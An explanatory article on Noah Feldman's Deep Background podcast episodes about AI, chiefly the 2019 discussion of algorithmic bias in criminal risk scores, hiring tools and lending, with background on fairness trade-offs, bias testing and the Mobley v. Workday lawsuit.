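# Noah Feldman's Deep Background podcast conversations on artificial intelligence

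## The podcast and its episodes on artificial intelligence

*Deep Background* was an interview podcast that the Harvard law professor Noah Feldman hosted from April 2019 to January 2022. Pushkin Industries, an audio company co-founded by the writer Malcolm Gladwell, published it. In a typical episode Feldman took a story in the news and questioned an expert about the history, science or law behind it. Two of the roughly 140 interviews deal directly with artificial intelligence. One, from September 2019, is about bias in the algorithms that lenders, employers and courts use. The other, from November of that year, is about deepfakes, which are realistic but false videos, images or recordings made with machine learning. Three later episodes, on Facebook's decisions about what its users may post, are more about what a technology company owes the public than about the technology.

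### The run of the show

The earliest dated episode listed in Pushkin Industries' *Deep Background with Noah Feldman* is "Is Merit Real?" (23 April 2019), a conversation about the college admissions scandal with Asha Rangappa, a former FBI agent and former dean of admissions at Yale Law School. Most episodes had one guest and ran for 30 to 45 minutes. Some closed with a short commentary by Feldman on unrelated news, so guests did not always have the full running time. The last part of Pushkin Industries' *A Solution for Algorithmic Bias* (2019), for example, is about Boris Johnson and Brexit.

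The subjects of the first year included black holes, the gang MS-13, gene-edited babies and the law on gig workers. On 28 February 2020 the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch predicted on the show that 40 to 70 per cent of the world's adults would catch the new coronavirus. For the next three months Feldman talked about little except the pandemic, sometimes in three or four episodes a week and often for less than half an hour.

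The show changed direction in January 2021, when it began a series on power in different fields. The series opened with an interview with the presidential historian Douglas Brinkley, released on the day of Joe Biden's inauguration. Feldman then interviewed the heads of a teachers' union and of the basketball players' union, a Yale dean, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum. The first Facebook interview came three weeks into the series and fit its theme, since it covered a private company's decision to silence a former president. Lipsitch returned on 27 January 2022 for the last original interview, which was about the omicron variant.

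Pushkin kept the feed open and used it for other programmes. In autumn 2024 it carried a season of the history podcast *Fiasco* on the disputed 2000 presidential election. Pushkin's listing for *Deep Background with Noah Feldman* also shows a *Fiasco* season on the Benghazi attack in September and October 2025, and a promotional episode for the climate series *Drilled* in May 2026. Feldman had recorded no new interviews for the feed by then. The only item about AI since he stopped is a paid IBM advertisement from June 2025, in which Gladwell visits a university in Georgia to see an AI assistant that lets trainee teachers practise on simulated pupils.

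### The host

Feldman is a constitutional lawyer who clerked for Justice David Souter at the US Supreme Court. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Noah Feldman*, he also served as senior constitutional adviser to the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led administration of occupied Iraq. He held the Felix Frankfurter chair at Harvard Law School during the podcast's run, and the Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that he became a University Professor, Harvard's highest faculty rank, in October 2025. He writes a column for Bloomberg and, according to Harvard's Center for Middle Eastern Studies' *Noah Feldman*, co-founded a consulting agency, Ethical Compass. *Garber appoints university professors* (2025) lists among his past projects Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions and issues binding rulings on them. In the Facebook episodes,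 he was therefore asking about an institution he had helped create.

### The relevant episodes

| Date | Episode | Guest, and post at the time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2019 | "A Solution for Algorithmic Bias" | Nicol Turner Lee, fellow at the Brookings Institution's Center for Technology Innovation; Talia Gillis, doctoral student in business economics at Harvard | 36 min |
| 23 November 2019 | "Truth in the Time of Deepfakes" | Danielle Citron, professor at Boston University School of Law | 34 min |
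| 10 February 2021 | "Inside Facebook's Decision to Ban Trump" | Monika Bickert, Facebook's vice president of content policy | 43 min |
| 6 May 2021 | "Understanding the Facebook Oversight Board Decision" (bonus) | None; Feldman comments alone | 16 min |
| 12 January 2022 | "Inside The Facebook Oversight Board" | Jamal Greene, co-chair of the Oversight Board and professor at Columbia Law School | 39 min |

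The guests on AI studied its effects on others. Turner Lee had recently co-written a Brookings report on algorithmic bias, the field's term for an automated system producing systematically worse results for one group of people. Gillis was a former student of Feldman's with a Harvard law degree, and the two had often discussed her research in his office. Citron was also a law professor. None of the three was defending a product, whereas Bickert and Greene both discussed decisions in which their own organisations had a part.

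Two other episodes in the feed cover related subjects. In "The Big Data Revolution", released on 2 December 2020, Feldman interviewed Eric Lander, the head of the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to its description, which does not mention machine learning, the episode covers how big data helped scientists search for COVID-19 vaccines. On 14 October 2020, the feed carried an episode on deepfakes from Lander's own podcast, *Brave New Planet*. Lander, not Feldman, hosted that episode, which runs an hour and thirteen minutes, about twice as long as the Citron interview.

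The show's transcripts are generated automatically and contain errors. In the transcript of the algorithmic-bias episode, Turner Lee appears as "Nicole Ternally", and COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess defendants, appears as "Compass". One of Gillis's technical terms, biased measurement, appears at one point as "biased German". The transcripts also run the speakers' turns together without labels, so readers have to infer from context who is speaking. They can mistake Feldman for the guest, because he often restates the guest's view in his own words before questioning it.

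### What the list leaves out

Feldman interviewed nobody from an AI laboratory such as OpenAI or DeepMind. Facebook had a large AI research group, but Bickert's job was the rules on content. The show's full back catalogue, which Pushkin Industries prints on the page for the last episode, *The Future of COVID-19 with Marc Lipsitch*, includes no episode described as being about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or about the risk that AI might cause a catastrophe. The words "artificial intelligence" appear only once in the descriptions of everything the feed carried between 2019 and January 2022, in the note to Lander's programme on deepfakes.

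A description of one or two sentences is weak evidence of what people said over forty minutes, and AI may well come up in passing in other episodes. In December 2021, for example, Hannah Kain, who ran a supply-chain company, talked about the need for better automation. From July 2021 Feldman also made bonus episodes for paying subscribers, which the public list does not itemise; he devoted that summer's to Supreme Court rulings. But a publisher would normally advertise an interview about AI risk, so the absence of one from the list is good reason to think there was none.

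The date is a likelier explanation than an aversion to large dangers, since Feldman gave an episode to the million species at risk of extinction, another to genetic engineering of babies, and dozens to the pandemic. Both AI interviews took place in 2019, when the news was about systems that ranked, scored and recommended, and about the first convincing fake videos. OpenAI published its description of GPT-3, the language model that first showed a wide audience how well a machine could write, on 28 May 2020, a little before the midpoint of the podcast's run. Feldman's guests that week were a critical-care doctor and a researcher on antibody tests. ChatGPT, which brought such models to the general public, came out on 30 November 2022, ten months after the podcast's last interview, so Feldman and his guests are not thinking of chatbots when they say "algorithm".

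Feldman later addressed AI safety in print. Harvard Law School's page *Noah Feldman* lists among his recent publications *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a January 2026 paper whose first named authors are Noam Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and Jack Boeglin. It would be a mistake to assume that the earlier podcast shared the concerns in that title.

### From training data to a score

The algorithmic-bias episode spends little time on how algorithms work, and its arguments are hard to judge without the basics. An algorithm here is a computer procedure that turns data about people into a score, a ranking or a decision. Feldman's opening examples range from trivial to serious: choosing who sees an advertisement for his podcast, rating credit applicants, making the first cut among job applicants, and predicting where crime will happen to direct police.

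A programmer can write a procedure like that by hand, for instance by deducting fifty points for every missed payment. In machine learning, the computer works out how many points to deduct from training data, the past examples from which the system derives its rules.

Take an invented lender with records of 10,000 old loans. Each record holds some facts about the borrower and the outcome, repaid or defaulted. Suppose the lender uses only two facts, the number of payments the borrower had missed in the previous two years (*x*₁) and the borrower's debt as a share of a year's income (*x*₂). A simple and common type of model, logistic regression, combines them into a single number,

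*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂,

and converts that number into a probability of default between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ determine how much each fact counts, and *b* sets the starting level. Before training, they can have any value, so the predictions are useless. The computer makes a prediction for each of the 10,000 borrowers and compares it with what happened. It records a penalty of −ln *p* for each borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − *p*) for each who repaid, so a confident wrong prediction gets a much larger penalty than a hesitant one. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total penalty, and repeats this until the total stops falling. A careful developer then tests the model on loans kept out of the training, because a model can fit old cases well and still predict new ones badly.

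Suppose training ends with *b* = −3, *w*₁ = 0.8 and *w*₂ = 2. A new applicant has missed one payment and owes half a year's income. Then *z* = −3 + 0.8 + 1 = −1.2, and *p* is about 0.23, a 23 per cent chance of default. With no missed payment, the same person's chance would be 12 per cent. The lender may refuse everyone above 20 per cent, or lend to all of them and charge the riskier ones more interest. The model supplies a probability, and a separate rule written by people turns it into a decision.

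In her interview, Turner Lee describes an algorithm as a black box that starts with an input and ends with an output. She uses "input" for both the training data and the facts about the person being scored. The 10,000 old loans are used once, to set the model's weights, and the new applicant's record is entered afterwards without changing the model. An applicant can therefore submit an accurate record and still get a poor score because of something in the old loans, such as which people the lender used to accept. The lender has no outcomes on file for the people it turned away, so the model learns nothing from them.

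### Why the workings are hard to inspect

With two weights, anyone can read off that a missed payment adds 0.8 to *z*. Commercial systems may use hundreds of facts and a more complicated model. Some examples are hundreds of decision trees whose results the computer adds up, or a neural network, in which layers of simple calculations feed into one another through thousands or millions of weights. Every weight in these models can be read, but no single weight corresponds to a reason. A missed payment may count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another, depending on the rest of their records.

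Overlap in the data makes this worse. If postcode and income carry much the same information, training can put the weight on either one and produce almost the same predictions. A small weight on postcode therefore doesn't prove that location played no part. This also makes it difficult to rule out a proxy, a permitted piece of data that largely reveals a forbidden one, as a postcode can reveal race. A model may also be obscure because the company refuses to show it to outsiders.

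Feldman takes up the problem in his closing remarks, saying that with a sophisticated system "we don't know what features of the data it cares the most about". That is fair, but he goes too far just before it when he suggests that one cannot know all the inputs. The developer knows, or can find out, which columns of data went in. How much each column contributed is unknown, though a developer can partly test this by shuffling one column at random among the applicants and measuring how much worse the predictions become, or by changing a single entry in one person's record and running the model again. Overlap between columns especially weakens the first test, because a model without accurate postcodes can recover most of the same information from income.

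A model can also be checked without understanding its weights. Before it decides any real cases, anyone with access to it can run it on the records of any group of people and see the scores it produces. Gillis based her proposal for lenders on this possibility.

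## Nicol Turner Lee on whether algorithms deepen discrimination

Turner Lee tells Feldman that bias enters first through skewed training data. She also attributes it to the developers. She says data science employs too few women, people of colour and older Americans, so a lot depends on "who's at the table" when a team designs a system. She takes care not to call developers racist, but says they have implicit biases, meaning assumptions about how the world works that they don't know they hold.

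Her two examples are real, but in both she departs from the published reporting, and the departures affect her argument.

### COMPAS and Amazon's hiring tool

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that a company called Northpointe sold to American courts and prisons. Turner Lee describes it as a tool to help judges decide how long to hold a defendant before sentencing. She is wrong about the design. According to ProPublica's 2016 investigation, *Machine Bias*, the main score predicts whether a person will commit another crime, not how long anyone should stay in jail. Broward County in Florida used it mostly to decide whom to release before trial. But judges elsewhere did see the scores at sentencing, where a score could lengthen a sentence. After reading them, a Wisconsin judge threw out a plea deal and gave a man who had stolen a lawnmower two years in prison. The prosecutor had asked for one year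 in a county jail. On appeal the judge cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have chosen that without COMPAS.

She also suggests that because police arrest black men more often, black men dominate the training data, and the program then recommends longer detention for them. She introduces this with "let's say", and it remains a hypothesis, because Northpointe kept its calculations secret and ProPublica measured the errors without seeing what produced them. Her explanation is weak at one step, since having many records from one group doesn't in itself raise that group's scores, and usually makes predictions about it more accurate. The harm arises if an arrest is a poorer sign of real offending for black people than for white people, for instance because police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily. Some of the program's 137 questions may also contribute to the disparity.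 None asks about race, but one asks whether a parent ever went to jail and another how many friends take illegal drugs.

Her other example is an Amazon program for finding engineers. She says that Amazon had released it a few months earlier, that it threw out any résumé hinting at a women's college or women's group, and that Amazon then took it off the market. Amazon never put it on the market. The Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that a team in Edinburgh began building it in 2014 as an experiment for Amazon's own use. The company realised by 2015 that the tool was treating women unfairly, and disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The tool gave candidates one to five stars, and it marked down, rather than rejected, résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Dastin's sources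 said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said recruiters never used the tool to evaluate anyone.

Turner Lee presents this as a case of implicit bias, but the problem Dastin describes could have arisen without a biased developer. The team trained 500 models on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models learned to favour verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Amazon neutralised the terms it had found but could not be sure that the models would not use others. A more varied team might have checked sooner, but this one found the problem within about a year. Amazon also abandoned the tool because it recommended unqualified people almost at random.

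### The algorithm or the society

Feldman asks Turner Lee how she knows that the algorithm is the problem. If racism in American society produced the arrests, a program trained on them may be reflecting the inequality without making it worse. "I think it's both," Turner Lee answers. She says a mathematical model will not undo structural racism, then turns to the make-up of the technology industry without explaining how anyone could tell whether an algorithm is worsening inequality or only reflecting it.

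ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 with their later criminal records. It had at least two years of follow-up for 7,214 people, and counted any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. The percentages below come from its counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
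| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share of those scored above "low" who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS scored above "low" | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those who reoffended whom COMPAS scored "low" | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the last two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be scored above "low", while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to be scored "low". Northpointe rejected the analysis and relied on the middle row, which shows that defendants scored above "low" reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both sides' figures were correct, but they disagreed about which of these rates should be equal across races for a score to be fair.

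A score can rarely have both kinds. Imagine two groups of 100 people, with 50 future reoffenders in group A and 20 in group B. A program flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and in each group 60 per cent of the people it flags go on to reoffend. In group A it flags 30 people correctly and 20 wrongly, and those 20 are 40 per cent of the 50 people who will not reoffend. In group B it flags 12 correctly and 8 wrongly, and those 8 are 10 per cent of the 80 who will not reoffend. Someone who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, even though nobody treated the groups differently.

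Suppose someone repairs this by flagging more people in group B until 40 per cent of its harmless members are on the list too. That makes 32 wrong flags beside the 12 right ones, and a flag in group B now signals a 27 per cent chance of reoffending against 60 per cent in group A. Northpointe's kind of fairness has gone. The general relation, which Alexandra Chouldechova set out in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), is

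false-alarm rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*,

where *b* is the share of the group that reoffends (its base rate), *v* the share of flagged people who do, and *s* the share of reoffenders whom the program flags. If two groups differ in *b*, they cannot match on the other three quantities unless the program makes no false alarms at all. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The only exceptions they found were equal base rates and perfect prediction.

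The formula reproduces the Broward figures. Replacing the black base rate with the white one, with the other two terms unchanged, lowers the black false-alarm rate from 45 to 27 per cent. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference in base rates, which supports Feldman's suspicion that the program was reflecting something outside itself. But "reoffended" here means "was arrested again". If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the measure of reoffending is wrong as well as the prediction, and no analysis of these records alone can detect the error.

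Turner Lee's answer of "both" is still defensible. The unequal arrest rates came from society, and the courts that adopted the score chose to hold some people partly because of what others like them had done. The secrecy was also an unnecessary choice, since researchers have matched the accuracy of such programs with simple models based on age and past crimes. Amazon's tool is an easier case, because its models marked a woman down because few women had applied for engineering jobs, which is no evidence of whether she is a good engineer.

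### Could an algorithm be fairer than a person?

Feldman then argues the other side. Years of data show that judges and employers are systematically biased. Rules against bias and a right of appeal have not fixed this, partly because people who sincerely mean to be fair still show bias when someone adds up their decisions. An algorithm has no unconscious mind and follows the rules it is given. Its makers can tell it to ignore race and train it to rely less on proxies for race. Its decisions could therefore be less racist than those of "the best intentioned human being".

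The step about rules is weaker than it sounds, because in machine learning nobody writes the rule that matters. Amazon's models did exactly what they were built to do, which was to find candidates resembling those in the old résumés, and no one intended the resulting penalty on the word "women's." Excluding race and its proxies is harder still. COMPAS already left out race, but Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica that dropping items correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, makes a score less accurate. Gillis's research directly tests whether exclusion works at all.

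Turner Lee objects to how companies behave rather than to either step. She says they rush products to market without asking how these will affect particular groups, and without auditing them from design through to use. She also wants developers to use data on race in experiments that look for bias, which is in tension with Feldman's plan to keep race out. The two can be reconciled if developers withhold race from the model when it scores people and use it afterwards to check the results. *Algorithmic Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2019), her Brookings report with Paul Resnick and Genie Barton, asks operators to complete a "bias impact statement", a set of questions about whom a system could harm and how they would find out. By the end of the interview she agrees that algorithms could break down barriers if the right people build them responsibly.

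The best evidence for Feldman had already been published. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jure Leskovec and colleagues studied bail decisions on about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they used differences between judges. Some judges are much more lenient than others, though courts assign them similar cases almost at random. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and had the model choose which of them to jail until its jailing rate equalled a strict judge's. They then compared the results with the strict judge's.

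Their main simulation showed that the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here chiefly meant failing to return to court, the risk that judges were required to weigh under New York law. This measure strengthens the study because missed court dates depend less than arrests on where the police patrol. The gains were almost as large when the researchers barred the model from jailing a larger share of black and Hispanic defendants than the judges had.

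This result strongly supports the claim that an algorithm can do better than people, but it gives weaker support to Feldman's method for achieving that, because the racial safeguard worked by taking race into account rather than ignoring it. The result also comes from a simulation, and real judges may override a recommendation or read too much into it. The model came from academics who spent years looking for its mistakes, a kind of care that Turner Lee finds missing in commercial products.

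### Films, loans and being left out

Turner Lee doesn't want this level of scrutiny for every algorithm, and says Netflix's serves her well. It recommends the black romantic films she likes, and her only complaint is that they run out. One of the two, apparently Feldman, points out that a customer's postcode gives a service some information about race. He adds that Netflix never suggests those films to him, a middle-aged white man. If it did, he might watch them, and producers might then make more. A poor recommendation matters little to him, but poor recommendations to millions of viewers could reduce the audience for black film-makers. This is the best point either of them makes about feedback, where a system's output shapes the data it later learns from.

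Feldman's harder case is a lender that sees he has been searching for payday loans, which are small, expensive advances on wages. Such a search plausibly signals that someone is short of money, and it is not racial on its face. Turner Lee admits that she struggles with this case. She objects that she might have been searching for her uncle, but this proves little, since any predictor will misjudge some people and a lender cares about the average. Her second example is better. She clicks on an advertisement for a high-interest credit card because she wonders why she is seeing it, and then gets more such advertisements. She conflates an advertiser's guess with a credit score here, but she is right that a consumer has no obvious way to see or correct such a profile.

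Asked at the end whether she is an optimist, Turner Lee says yes, but warns that communities can also be harmed by being left out of the data. Algorithms can catch chronic disease early and adapt lessons to a pupil, and she expects communities that miss these benefits to end up with more illness, more incarceration and less education. The claim about incarceration is hard to reconcile with her account of COMPAS, in which black men were overrepresented in the data. Whether people are better off in the data depends on who will use it, since medical data can help the people it describes, while arrest records mostly help others decide what to do with them. She has since written about exclusion in *Digitally Invisible* (2024), a book about Americans without adequate internet access.

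### Hiring tools since 2025

For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and a colleague had five language models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models rated women above men with similar qualifications, the reverse of Amazon's hiring tool, and rated black men lower. The differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. Companies have since replaced those models, so the exact figures are out of date, but the results show that it is unsafe to guess the direction of a bias from an earlier case.

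A human making the final decision does not reliably correct the algorithm either. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim, Anna-Maria Gueorguieva and a colleague asked 528 people to choose candidates with help from a simulated AI. With no AI or a neutral one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90 per cent of the time.

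New York City has tried the remedy Turner Lee asked for. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement had been ineffective, with misdirected complaints and only superficial checks of employers' posted audits. The article also reports that, since October 2026, Connecticut employers cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool.

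The largest test is a lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI hiring tools and got none of them. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections came within hours, and his lawyers say the mention of Morehouse College on his résumé could have indicated his race. They allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces, much as Amazon trained its own on past applicants. Workday disputes this. It told Reuters, in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), that its technology looks only at qualifications, not traits such as race or age. This is close to the safeguard Feldman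 proposed.

The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. The case continues on disparate impact, the doctrine under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice and prove that it caused the disparity. They need not show whether the bias began with the software or with the society behind its data, so the court can partly avoid Feldman's first question. Lin also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, though not as an employment agency, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

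In May 2025 she let applicants over 40 join the age claim. The bar for this step is low, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted. More than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software penalises signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. In September the plaintiffs asked for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability.

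Workday asked her on 10 November 2026 to refuse those classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. The company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that applicants report the same rejections and silences whether or not the employer had switched the features on. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. If that is right, it illustrates Turner Lee's point about testing: nobody can measure a disparity by age or race if the records omit that trait. Lin has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate, and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

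## Talia Gillis on testing lending algorithms for bias

Turner Lee wants companies to audit their algorithms but doesn't tell Feldman how an audit would work. Gillis, his second guest in the same episode, proposes a method. Her doctoral research at Harvard was about how lenders use algorithms to set interest rates, and both papers behind the interview include thanks to Feldman for his comments. She starts from the view that nobody can say in advance whether an algorithm will widen or narrow the gaps between groups. Many of the facts lenders rely on are already biased, and what an algorithm does with them depends partly on the kind of bias.

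### Biased world and biased measurement

Gillis uses "biased world" for data that correctly record a disadvantage discrimination helped cause. If employers underpay women, a woman's low income is still a fact about her, and the lender who charges her more because of it did not underpay her. Gillis uses "biased measurement" for data that record one group's real qualities less accurately than another's. In the interview, she gives the example of someone with several jobs, such as an Uber driver. A lender fully counts one regular salary but may discount the driver's earnings or miss some of them.

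Suppose three people apply to the invented lender whose model was *z* = −3 + 0.8*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, where *x*₁ is the number of missed payments and *x*₂ is debt as a share of annual income. All the figures are invented too. Each applicant owes $20,000 and has missed no payments. The first is a bookkeeper who earns $40,000 a year. The second is a driver who also earns $40,000, but from three irregular jobs, and only half of it appears on his payslips. The third is a bookkeeper whose employers have held back her pay and promotions because she is a woman, so she earns $20,000.

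| | True income | Income on payslips | Predicted chance of default, from payslips | Predicted chance of default, from bank statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | $40,000 | $40,000 | 12% | 8% |
| Driver | $40,000 | $20,000 | 27% | 8% |
| Underpaid bookkeeper | $20,000 | $20,000 | 27% | 18% |

The lender refuses anyone above 20 per cent, so it turns away both the driver and the underpaid bookkeeper. Then it starts to read bank statements, which show everything the driver earns and show that all three applicants have paid their rent on time. Suppose a clean rent record takes 0.5 off *z* and the other weights stay the same. The driver's score now matches the better-paid bookkeeper's, because the gap between them came entirely from the lender's records.

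The underpaid bookkeeper also gets her loan, thanks to the rent record, but the lender still puts her risk at more than twice the other bookkeeper's. More accurate data can't change that, since she has half as much money to repay with. Someone would have to decide that she shouldn't bear the whole cost, and then perhaps make lenders charge her less than her risk implies or pursue the employers for underpaying. Extra data may even hurt her, because some lenders now consider what device an applicant uses, and a cheap phone could be another sign of low pay.

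Gillis's main real example of biased measurement is the credit score, which has traditionally rewarded people for repaying loans from large institutions and ignored rent paid on time. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) adds that a lender is arguably more responsible for biased measurement than for a biased world, since it may be able to measure differently. Lawyers disagree over whether using data that reflect a biased world counts as discrimination. But she doubts that the law can rest on the distinction, because many real inputs contain both kinds of bias. The driver with three irregular jobs, for example, may have them because firms with regular jobs would not hire him. A statistician can see that income varies with race without being able to tell how much of the variation comes from the world and how much from the way income is measured.

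### Feldman's challenge

Feldman asks how anyone would notice an algorithm making measurement bias worse. "We never truly know what's going on," Gillis answers, and he tells her that this scares a lot of people. She replies that the uncertainty is equally a problem for the critics, because the claim that algorithms are bound to hurt minorities needs evidence too. Feldman accepts the logic but argues on the sceptics' behalf that people who know how the world has treated disadvantaged groups expect to find more discrimination rather than "magic".

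Gillis responds by criticising the present system, in which many Americans have no credit history or score, and people who cannot borrow lose a means of building wealth. *The Input Fallacy* reports that in 2010, 11 per cent of American adults had no credit record and another 8.3 per cent had one too thin or too old to score. Gillis argues that anyone who blocks the new methods is defending this system. Feldman asks whether the system is so bad that the experiment is worth trying, and she agrees.

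This is a good reason to run the experiment, but it gives sceptics no way to predict the result, and the evidence she cites in the paper is mixed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, reported in 2019 that one algorithmic lender's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower. Andreas Fuster and colleagues predicted from mortgage data that machine learning would slightly narrow the racial gap in approvals but widen the gap in interest rates, with black and Hispanic borrowers paying more. Her remark about never knowing is stronger than her position requires, because she thinks a regulator can find out how an algorithm affects prices, even if it cannot find out why.

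### Why removing inputs fails

Discrimination law has mostly focused on the inputs to a decision. Goldman Sachs defended itself on that basis in November 2019, two months after the interview, when a man complained that his credit limit was twenty times his wife's. The bank said its algorithms "do not know your gender". Gillis considers this a poor defence, because other facts about a person can serve as proxies for gender.

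In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Jann Spiess (2019) tried it on 1990 mortgage applications from the Boston area, which include the applicants' race. The files record whether a lender approved each loan but not whether the borrower repaid it, so they simulated the defaults, estimating each applicant's risk from the approval decisions and adjusting the overall level to match real default rates. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants, with about fifty facts about each, and used it to predict the risk of 2,000 others.

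With race among the inputs, the model predicted different risks for white, black and Hispanic applicants. Removing race changed little. Also removing the ten variables most closely correlated with race narrowed the gap but did not close it. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis used the same data to show that an algorithm can work out an applicant's age and marital status from the remaining facts. She also found that the ordinary credit information in the files predicted race better than postcodes did, so banning postcodes, the most notorious proxy, would leave better predictors in place. A stricter rule could limit lenders to an approved list of facts, but she objects that the list would probably consist of the traditional ones, which would exclude the same people as before.

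Ignoring race can even make the gaps larger. If credit scores understate the reliability of black borrowers, a model that includes race can learn to give their scores less weight, while a model without it has to weight scores the same way for everyone. Gillis's simulations include a case where the model that uses race produces smaller differences in price. That counts against Feldman's suggestion to Turner Lee that an algorithm programmed to disregard race would be fairer than a person. But lenders can't act on the finding, because US credit law forbids them to consider race when assessing applicants.

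Inspecting the finished model is not much more useful. Gillis and Spiess drew ten samples from the same simulated population and ran on each a lasso, a method that selects the most useful variables. The selected variables differed considerably between samples, but the predictions for each racial group stayed much the same. A court trying to find which variable caused the gap could therefore reach a different answer for each version of the model, even though the versions set prices in practically the same way.

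The simulation shows convincingly that exclusion can fail, since a single realistic example is enough to show that. It can't be used to estimate how large the gaps are in real lending, and the authors warn against this. The artificial defaults come from lenders' decisions in 1990, so the "risk" that the model predicts may include some unfairness from those decisions.

### Testing the outcomes

Before any real customer applies, Gillis would run the lender's pricing rule on a set of borrowers and look at the resulting prices. When a mortgage broker sets the final rate face to face, nobody knows the prices until customers have paid them. In the interview, she describes comparing the test results with a baseline, such as the lender's traditional method, to see whether the new rule widens or narrows the price gaps between groups.

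Gillis and Spiess call their version a "discrimination stress test", after the tests that US regulators have run on banks since 2009 to see how they would fare in a hypothetical recession. The regulator assembles a population of hypothetical borrowers whose race, sex and age it knows. It applies the lender's rule to them, compares the prices for different groups, and checks whether any difference exceeds a tolerance it has set. If it uses the same population for every lender, it can compare them. It should keep the exact data secret, because a lender that had them could adjust its rule to pass the test only for those borrowers. The lender doesn't need records of race, which it usually has no duty to collect outside mortgage lending. A similar test could work around the missing ages in the Workday case.

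A lender could pass or fail the test depending on which borrowers the regulator picked. The authors applied the same rule to two parts of their Boston data. The predicted risks of the racial groups were very similar in the more rural areas but quite different in Suffolk County, which includes much of the urban area.

The regulator must also decide who counts as "similarly situated", the legal term for people a lender should treat alike. Gillis and Spiess point out that the more characteristics borrowers must share before the regulator compares them, the less disparity it will find. If they must share everything that predicts default, the algorithm passes by definition. In the example of the three invented applicants, a regulator that compares people with the same true income will catch a lender overcharging the driver. If it compares people with the same payslip income, it will match him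 with the underpaid bookkeeper, find that they pay the same, and miss the faulty measurement. Whether the bookkeeper has a complaint of her own depends on whether the regulator accepts low income as a fair reason for a higher price.

### Who sets the limit, and what the regulator can see

Gillis and Spiess leave lawmakers and regulators to set the tolerance and to decide who is similarly situated, which they consider more a moral question than a statistical one. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis likewise gives no exact test, because she says people still disagree about what discrimination is. This is candid, and the dispute over COMPAS shows that reasonable measures of fairness can conflict, but it leaves the hardest decision to others. Her baseline comparison is the more practical part of the proposal, because a regulator can check whether a new method makes things worse without first deciding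 what a perfectly fair lender would charge. But a lender with a very bad record can pass by improving only slightly.

The test can show that one group pays more, but not whether its members are riskier. The regulator also needs a test population for which it has every fact the algorithm uses. Mortgage files come close to providing one. *The Input Fallacy* mentions a car-loan company whose system uses 2,700 characteristics, and a test population for that system would be much harder to build.

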